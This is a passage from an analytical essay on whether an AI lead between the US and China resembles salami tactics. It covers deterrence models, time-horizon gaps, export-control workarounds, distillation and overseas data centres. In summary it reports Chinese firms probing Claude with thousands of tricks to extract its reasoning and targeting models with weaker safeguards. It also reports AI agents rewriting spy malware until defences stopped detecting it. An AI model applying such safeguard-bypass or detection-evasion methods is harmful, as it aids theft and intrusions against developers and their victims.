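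These pressures depend on what leaders believe, so they could grow even if the technology doesn't change. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders that AI may transform the world could make them more likely to attack a rival over it, but not telling them seems crazy too.

The report recommends making attacks less rewarding. If AGI requires enormous data centres, a country should build several, spread them out and harden them, so that its progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would reduce a rival's temptation to strike. It would also weaken MAIM, which relies on each side being able to disable the other's AI.

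They find that a state is likelier to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one, which is harder to fit with the argument about slicing. In that argument, as in most discussion of MAIM, the danger is that a country that is behind will attack the leader. In Fearon's terms, a leader about to lose its monopoly is the declining state, but it is still the stronger one, so it can expect smaller losses from attacking than a weaker state could.

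Schub found some evidence for this pattern in past rivalries. He looked at 113 cases in which a rival had a nuclear programme and 16 shifts in strength among major powers. Declining states were more likely to start a preventive conflict when they were much stronger than the rising one. Going from a fairly even pair, such as Egypt and Iraq, to a very uneven one, such as the United States and Iraq, raised the estimated probability of such a conflict by 21 percentage points from a starting level of 16 per cent. He took this as good news for the United States and China, because a shift between nearly equal powers has to be large to upset the bargaining.

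There are few cases, and what drives a country to seek nuclear weapons may also make others want to attack it. But if the pattern held for AI, an American monopoly on AGI would remove much of Schub's reason for optimism, because the United States and China would no longer be nearly equal. The danger of an American attack on China might then be greatest when China's AI was about to catch up.

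## Can an AI lead be cut into slices?

Whether China is about to catch up depends on what one measures and on the progress of both countries. A lead in AI is the gap between two countries' progress, so it can grow or vanish without either doing anything to the other. By contrast, a state that holds seven of ten disputed islets will still hold seven next month unless someone seizes one.

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the files needed to run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared Kimi's score on an index of general AI ability with those of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The first closed model to match it, the American Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind. The gap had grown only because 29 days had passed without a better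 open model. On this measure, the follower falls a day further behind every day until it releases something new, then makes up the distance all at once.

### Three months behind, or seven

Raschka compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, so in open models the United States trails China by about three months. Companies in both countries may also have better models they have not released.

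The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports separate tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag of two slightly older Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of such estimates, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture.

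Open models also appear further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test data are public and eight to ten months where they are private. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers trained their models on similar questions.

On another index, Kimi was close behind the leader. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5, the only model ahead of it. Raschka's index comes from the same firm.

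The American lead is much bigger when measured in chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese official judging whether China has lost ground can therefore reach very different answers depending on the measure used.

### How three months became twelve hours

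A lead that stays the same in months can grow greatly in other units. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months, so the follower's horizon is about 15 hours when the leader's is about 27, a gap of 12 hours. A year earlier, on the same trend, the leader's horizon was 2.7 hours and the follower's was 1.5, a gap of 1.2 hours. The gap in hours grew tenfold over the year, while the lag stayed at three months.

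| | Leader | Follower | Gap | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, on the trend | 2.7 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.8 | 3 months |
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours | 1.8 | 3 months |
| November 2027, if both keep pace | 272 hours | 153 hours | 119 hours | 1.8 | 3 months |
| November 2027, if the follower is half as fast | 272 hours | 48 hours | 224 hours | 5.7 | 9 months |

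The last row shows how a small lead could compound. A follower that improves half as fast as the leader falls another half a month behind every month. This could happen if the leader's models speed up its own research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down. A company that had such AI three months before its rivals might use those months to get much further ahead, even if the rivals lost no chips, data or people.

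The figures for 2025 were calculated by running the trend backwards, and the measured horizon was already longer than they suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by January 2026, had a horizon of about five hours. With that starting point, the gap would have been 2.2 hours and would since have grown about fivefold. The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is several times wider than the whole gap between leader and follower in the example.

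An extra hour of time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to military power. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Models do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google had seen in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Armies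 also need factories, munitions and trained crews, which a model that can complete longer tasks doesn't supply.

Suppose that writing the control software for a new drone takes a skilled engineer ten hours. On the trend, the leader's AI would succeed at this task in about half its attempts by June 2026, and the follower's AI would do so by September. Only the leader would have the ability for those three months. A steady three-month lead gives the leader the same three months alone with each new ability, whether the task takes an engineer one hour or a hundred, and however large the gap grows between the lengths of task the two AIs can do. How much that harms the rival depends on what the leader does in those months.

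### What a pause does to a lead

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks and now planned to start in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop but wants companies to slow down enough to handle the dangers. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

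If a leader stood still for six weeks, a follower three months behind would close half the gap. In the example, it would go from 15 hours to 20 while the leader stayed at 27. But Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 3 per cent of a three-month lead, though he thinks the model behind the estimate gives a slightly low figure.

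Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one. If Anthropic kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The waiting period would apply to every new model, whereas the delay to pretraining happens once.

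A pause by one company takes even less from its country's lead, because another American company may move ahead in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages anyway, in which case the pause would have delayed it little. And if the new security keeps Chinese spies from stealing the next model, the delay might lengthen the American lead.

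A state that takes an islet can wait a year for its rival to calm down and still hold the islet when it is ready to take the next. The United States spread its seizures in Florida over nearly a decade. An AI leader that really stopped would lose its lead within months, so it can't use pauses to calm a rival in this way. Lifland still wants American companies to pause, partly to show China that they are serious about a joint slowdown. He considers such an agreement probably necessary, because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that.

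### Do the losses add up?

Territorial losses add up, so a state that loses one islet a year has lost ten after a decade, whereas a country that trails in AI by three months throughout that decade is still three months behind at the end.

Particular leads can also disappear quickly. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that Zhipu's model had strong abilities of the same kind. If Beijing had counted Mythos as a loss in the spring, it could have considered most of that loss recovered by the autumn, without sabotaging a data centre or making any demands.

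But Anthropic had used those months to give Mythos first to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, for about 1,000 dollars each. Once users have installed a fix, though, GLM-5.3 can't exploit that flaw, so part of the advantage outlasts the lead. With a similar head start, an intelligence agency could break into a rival's networks and leave itself a way back in, an army could start producing a new weapon, and a company could sell a better product and spend the profits on chips. Gains like these can accumulate, and a rival can't make up for them just by training an equally good model.

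Whether small steps in AI add up to military dominance depends on how AI ability turns into power. Power may rise a little with every step, because each new model slightly improves the leader's drones, planning and repairs. The follower's losses would then add up much as losses of land do, for as long as it fails to catch up. Or there may be a threshold, so that the early steps hardly affect the follower but the last one leaves it unable to resist.

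Steady technical progress can produce such a threshold. Suppose a country relies on six missile submarines to deter an attack, and its rival is using AI to find them. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding all six is 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent. At 90 per cent for each submarine, the chance of finding all six is 53 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 94 per cent. The rival's engineers could therefore achieve a great deal by improving from 10 to 50 per cent and still leave the deterrent almost intact, but the much smaller improvement from 90 to 99 per cent would remove most of what remained.

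Salami tactics fail at a threshold that both sides can see. The threshold is like the river in Fearon's model, where the defender fights over the first few metres on its own bank because losing them means losing everything. In the earlier worked example, with even odds and a war that harms the rival by 1, fighting now is worth 4 to the rival. If the leader's next step would raise the leader's odds of winning to 90 per cent, waiting is worth only the 0.5 that the rival gets from one more period of peace. The rival therefore attacks before that step, however small the earlier steps were.

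### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe in a threshold of this kind, since they expect a state with the only superintelligence to find a way round nuclear deterrence. Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI will not give any state a first strike that reliably destroys a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are very complex, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. The defender can also respond in many ways, such as building decoys, moving its forces at random, disconnecting its systems from networks or delivering its warheads by other means. In the submarine example, a country that doubled its fleet to 12 would cut a rival's chance of finding them all from 53 to 28 per cent, even if the rival still found each one nine times out of ten.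 Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups to make biological or chemical weapons, or to undermine societies from within.

A leader needs to be very confident before it attacks, which supports Fearon's argument. A 94 per cent chance of finding every submarine leaves a 6 per cent chance of losing several cities. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that people are bad at predicting what something far cleverer than them would invent. That is true, but it would equally support putting the threshold anywhere, or having no threshold. Fearon's argument, however, concerns only national survival. A country protected by its own nuclear weapons could still steadily lose the ability to win a fight over an island, a shipping lane or a satellite.

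Even if no threshold exists, fear of one could prompt an attack, as Patell and Guest argue. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who also wrote chapters for the 2025 collection, share this worry.

A rival that believes in a threshold but doesn't know where it lies is in a position much closer to slicing. Suppose that one future step will raise the leader's odds from 50 to 90 per cent and that the others will change nothing. Nobody can tell in advance which step it will be. Let h be the chance that it is the next one. If the rival waits one period and then fights, it can expect

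0.5 + 0.9 × 4 × (1 − h)

The 0.5 is the rival's half of what is in dispute for one more period. The 4 is the value of fighting later if the odds are still even, and fighting is worth nothing once the leader has crossed the threshold. Fighting now is also worth 4, so the rival waits as long as h is no more than about 2.8 per cent. A 2.8 per cent chance of losing 40 points is an average loss of 1.1 points, the same loss the rival would accept from a leader that grew steadily at home.

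If the rival expects 50 steps, any of which could be the decisive one, the first carries a 2 per cent risk and the rival lets it pass. Each safe step makes the next more dangerous, because fewer remain. After 15 safe steps, the next carries a 2.9 per cent risk, and the rival attacks. The chance that it would have lost before then is 30 per cent. If a war would harm the rival by 2 instead of 1, it lets 37 steps pass, and the chance that it waits too long is 74 per cent.

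In this version the rival gives up a little safety each time, and each decision to wait makes sense on its own. This is probably the best case for comparing an AI lead with a salami. It works even without agreement about whether the threshold is real, as long as the rival thinks it might be.

### Has anyone chosen the size of the steps?

*Salami Tactics* calls salami tactics "a policy (not an outcome)", so a long series of small losses is not enough to show that a rival used them. A state that grows strong through a hundred small advances has used salami tactics only if it kept the advances small because of its rival.

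AI companies set their pace mainly by what their researchers have discovered, how many chips they can get and what their competitors are about to release. A government that wanted to keep Beijing calm would probably have kept each step small, but the companies have not. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's central estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12.

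Rivalry with China also seems to make American companies go faster. One of Amodei's reasons for not pausing is to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and Brundage thinks competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A state using salami tactics would speed up if its rival stopped watching, whereas American companies would have one less reason to hurry if China left the race.

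Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a developer choosing a slower pace. The company made the decision itself, without Washington setting the date, and announced it publicly, citing safety and security. Nothing suggests that it was trying to stay below a level that would provoke China.

A government could still adopt salami tactics later. Maass allows for opportunism, so a government could find that its companies had given it a large lead and start using that lead to take one small thing after another from a rival. The salami tactics would begin with the first thing it took, and the years of research that made them possible would still have been ordinary growth.

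### Maass's five conditions

An AI leader with no policy of salami tactics might still find one attractive. Maass's first condition, that the rival would suffer heavily from retaliating, clearly holds if retaliation means missiles, because China would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. It holds less well for covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny. Maass expects a state using salami tactics to protect the targets its rival is likely to hit, and American companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway.

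It is harder to say whether a rival could reverse the gain. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but researchers will remember how they built the model, so in that sense an advance in AI is more permanent than an airstrip. But a rival that can't reverse the advance may still be able to match it. Zhipu needed only about five months to produce a model with abilities like those of Mythos, whereas a defender that can't reverse a land grab is stuck with the loss. Maass's second condition therefore holds when a rival tries to destroy the gain, but often fails when the rival tries to catch up.

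The third condition is that the grab takes little effort. Madison started in Florida with one agent, while Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in a single quarter. Customers and investors pay for this, so it need not strain the American budget, but it is not a cheap probe. Maass also thinks salami tactics work best against a rival's peripheral interests. A remote reef may be peripheral to the defender, but China is unlikely to see AI as peripheral when it might decide China's future military position.

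An AI leader would also struggle to meet the fourth condition, which is to calm its rival's fear of further gains. Companies announce new models in advance, publish charts of their progress and say they hope to build superintelligence. Madison claimed, largely falsely, that private adventurers had acted on their own. A similar excuse would be more truthful for AI, since American AI companies are private and many of their customers want better medicine and software. But it would reassure a rival only about motives, and China would have as much reason to worry about an accidental shift in power as about a planned one.

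The expectation of further gains is the easiest condition to meet, since a company can use each model to help build the next. On land, this condition favours the state that has just taken something, because the captured outpost becomes a base for the next landing and the defender has one fewer. In AI, the follower can expect further gains too. Moonshot can use Kimi K3.1 Pro to help build its successor, whatever Anthropic does with Claude.

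## Which moves in the AI contest still resemble encroachment?

In July 2026 the American government accused Moonshot of copying Claude and using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi models, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. If the accusations are true, Moonshot crossed limits that others had set, which is closer to what Rákosi or Madison did than a company training a model entirely on its own.

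Four kinds of move in the AI contest still resemble encroachment because they cross a line someone else has set. Developers copy their rivals' models, companies evade export controls, great powers compete for footholds in third countries, and governments use AI for intrusions they would once have made without it. In the first two, China is encroaching and the United States is defending. Delaney and MIRI feared the reverse, a leader that creeps ahead while its rival hesitates.

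### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A developer can also distill a competitor's model without seeing its weights, by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had gained access anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported larger campaigns and four more companies.

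| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

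Each step is small. The February figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own and suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

The copiers also probed for weak points. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful tricks on a larger scale. Zhipu wanted Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but found the model too well protected. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Altman's challengers chose land without a garrison for much the same reason.

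In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It says that the companies deliberately spread their requests over many providers and routes so that no single provider would notice. This resembles encroachment because the splitting is deliberate, which nobody has shown in the American development of AI. But the companies did it to avoid detection, whereas a state that slices territory usually expects the defender to notice.

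Anthropic responded mostly by banning accounts, which did the copiers little harm. When it banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved to a second. DeepSeek's campaign in July was about 80 times as large as the one Anthropic had exposed in February. That growth looks like the behavior of Gieczewski's challenger, who asks for more after each demand that goes unpunished, though Anthropic may just have become better at finding the traffic.

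### What copying takes away

Anthropic still has Claude after Alibaba has copied it. It loses only part of its lead over Alibaba and whatever sales the copy takes. Anthropic described the loss in stronger terms, telling American lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign turned hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for America's competitors, according to the legal website Lawfare.

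Distillation requires a leader's model to copy, so it can bring a follower close to the leader but probably can't take it past without research of its own. The American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but it is unclear how much of China's progress comes from it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures don't measure its share.

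Parts of the advisory are also careless. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but it includes GPT-5 among them, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. Anthropic's evidence is more specific, since Anthropic matched some accounts to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. But Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls against them.

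In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce defended the accused companies, saying that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies, but copies can also be made quickly. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and promised countermeasures if Washington acted. The ministry's comparison with American companies leaves out permission, since Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for anyone to download, while Anthropic tries to keep Chinese developers out.

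The line here is a company's terms of service, which a government is increasingly willing to support. The agencies say the copying went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it.

An American company can make the next slice harder to take, though nobody can make Alibaba's models unlearn what they have already learned. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes the transcripts less useful as training material, and the agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect a copier. Such measures seem to have some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter.

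Copying also sent data from the copiers' own side to an American company. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese army, was analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military buildings. The customer thought the footage was going to Moonshot's own model, Kimi, but Moonshot was sending it to Anthropic.

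Stealing a model's weights would be a fait accompli rather than a gradual move, because the thief would get the whole model at once. The September accusations concern answers, not weights. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that such a theft would count as a kind of sabotage, because it shrinks the gap between the two countries. It would shrink the gap without destroying anything, though the thief would still need chips to run the model.

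### Chips built to fit the rules

American export controls come closest to Schelling's boy at the water's edge. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of chips that reached two thresholds, one for how much arithmetic they could do and one for how fast they could exchange data with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did the same arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia followed it with the H800, a version of its stronger H100 that also exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

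In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and set limits based on a chip's processing power and how densely the chip packed it. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, which scored 2,368 points against a limit of 2,400 for chips of its kind. The H20 also had more and faster memory than the H100. The rule did not count memory, which matters a good deal for running a finished model.

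That December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around her limits and China could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia kept selling the H20 in China throughout 2024. The government did not require a licence for those sales until April 2025, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the same scale, nearly seven times as much as the H20. Unlike the boy's parents, who still wanted him near the shore, the government had relaxed its own limit.

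Schelling thought salami tactics suit commitments with no sharp edge, but a precise limit also leaves room for them if it doesn't cover what the defender wants to protect. Washington was concerned about China's ability to train powerful AI, but it based its chip export limits on a few measurements that only roughly tracked that ability. Because the limits were exact, Nvidia knew how far it could go.

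Nvidia, the company doing the slicing, is American and obeyed each rule as written, so the American government could stop it by publishing a new rule, with no risk of war. A new rule would mean lost sales for one of the country's most valuable companies and perhaps Chinese countermeasures. Salami tactics should be hard to use against a defender who can respond this easily. The United States still took a year to restrict the A800 and longer to restrict the H20, and then it changed its mind, because it was divided over how much the sales mattered.

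A new export rule doesn't bring back chips already sold. DeepSeek, for example, kept its H800s when the limits changed. But after a few years an old chip is a poor substitute for a new one, so this loss fades, unlike the loss of an islet.

### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can also use an American chip without importing it, by renting time on one in Malaysia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*. (The American government now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI of any kind.) The bureau wants to stop companies from using remote computing to avoid controls that already apply to shipments.

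The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already providing such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

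"Significant" means more than 12 million points of processing power, on the same scale as before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 760 chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

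The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one, so a company could not get around it by renting 700 chips at each of 20 linked sites. Twenty unconnected sites could still run finished models for customers, or small experiments, but they could not easily share a single large training run. In this respect, the rule fairly closely matches what Washington wants to prevent. One obvious gap is the exemption for systems that recommend products and videos. A Chinese company that rents chips for that purpose might be tempted to use them for something else.

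Whether the earlier rentals were legal is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's statements on this "contestable". One would expect an effective salami tactic to leave room for this kind of dispute. A company that rented chips in Johor could argue that it had exported nothing, much as the boy with his feet in the water could argue that he was not in it.

Smuggling is harder to classify as encroachment. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China. At perhaps $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Smugglers break a clear rule and hope nobody notices, so a successful shipment sets no precedent.

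Many cases fall between renting and smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, so nobody may send them controlled American goods without a licence, which the department will normally refuse. Six are tied to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the seventh is a subsidiary of Alibaba (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Investigators had suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Even after two years, the government cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

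Rented computing power is the easiest of these gains to reverse, since the owner can switch it off. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 may be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design makes up for the difference.

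Anthropic argues that blocking distillation and restricting chips reinforce each other, because large-scale copying needs chips too. That is plausible, and both measures protect the American lead. But each also removes a peaceful way for China to keep up. A government that is behind has the least reason to attack while it can still catch up, so if the United States stops every small Chinese gain, the fear behind MAIM becomes more realistic.

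### Footholds in other countries

A data centre in Abu Dhabi is there because the Emirati government wants it, so neither the United States nor China takes anything from the host by building one. But either of them can lose its own place in the country.

G42, the leading AI company of the United Arab Emirates, used to rely on Huawei equipment and hold shares in Chinese technology companies, which annoyed American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The following April, Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement that both governments had helped shape. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That November the Commerce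 Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

No single step in that series would have justified more than a complaint from Beijing. The steps added up, and each made the next easier, as happens when a state takes territory bit by bit. But China lost customers and influence, not something it owned, and the decision belonged to the Emirates. China could have made a better offer. It could hardly retaliate against the Americans there without quarrelling with a country that sells it oil.

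G42 had already switched sides once, so such footholds can change hands. A second switch would be harder because so many American chips are installed and the engineers know how to use them. The United States also has leverage because G42 needs a licence for each new batch. But a data centre in the Gulf lacks the protection that Schelling thought every country's own soil has. China could more easily doubt that Washington would fight for Abu Dhabi than that it would fight for Virginia.

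Both governments now promote AI abroad. Under an executive order of July 2025, the American AI Exports Program helps groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, models and applications. In the same month, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it wants AI that is "open, inclusive, universally beneficial". The open models that Chinese companies give away do not exclude competitors, since a ministry in Nairobi can run Kimi on American chips and use Claude as well. The hardware does exclude competitors, as does any promise to keep the other side's hardware out.

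This has affected Malaysia more sharply than it has the Emirates. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the United States if the supplier files certain reports. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor with chips with fewer formalities than a Malaysian company can. Data centres in the region have started to look for American clients to replace the Chinese ones, according to The Business Times.

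Under the rule, the United States may also restrict imports from countries whose governments "tolerate evasion", or make it harder for them to buy chips. A state may decide who gets its technology, but from Malaysia it can look as though the United States is deciding, one rule at a time, which customers Malaysian companies may have. If this is encroachment, the United States, which is ahead in AI, is encroaching on Malaysia.

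### Old intrusions with new tools

States broke into each other's networks long before they had AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a spying operation whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators used Claude at every stage of their attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

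The spies took familiar small steps. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days taking the kit apart. To reach particular guests, they took over hotel Wi-Fi through the companies that ran it. They linked their own hidden browsers to the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and turned off read receipts to avoid notice. Outside Europe, they took more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

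The line in these cases is the victim's control over its own networks, which everyone agrees belongs to the victim. The drone maker still has its software, as Anthropic still has Claude. But Russia can use what it learned to bring down Ukrainian drones, so copying can still take something away from the owner on the battlefield. The victims can change their passwords and remove the intruders, but that won't make the stolen information secret again.

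AI reduced the effort needed for the next intrusion. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognise a piece of malicious software, because the attacker had to write a new one. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and rewrote the tools until they went undetected. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round new defences faster than defenders build them. AI therefore helps intruders meet Maass's third condition for salami tactics, that each grab takes little effort.

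None of this required a lead in AI. Russia has no model that matches the best American ones, and the spies used an American company's model. A country that leads in AI can keep its strongest models away from such people, and Anthropic found that none of the cyberattacks it describes used its top models. The leading country can also watch what intruders do with its weaker models, which is how Anthropic learned so much about this group. Anthropic would have seen nothing if the spies had downloaded an open model and run it themselves.

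A state with a lead in AI could use it to take territory in slices. Suppose it claims a reef and sends uncrewed boats a little closer each month, using AI to steer them and to predict when the defender's coastguard will be elsewhere. If AI also made a war more harmful to the defender, Fearon's model implies that the defender would tolerate larger slices. The AI that steers the boats may have taken years of ordinary research, but the defender can still see that it is losing the reef. It can follow Maass's advice and station its own forces there first, but uncrewed boats would make a weaker garrison than soldiers because a challenger could sink them without killing anybody.

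## Does drawing a line around AI development make slicing possible?

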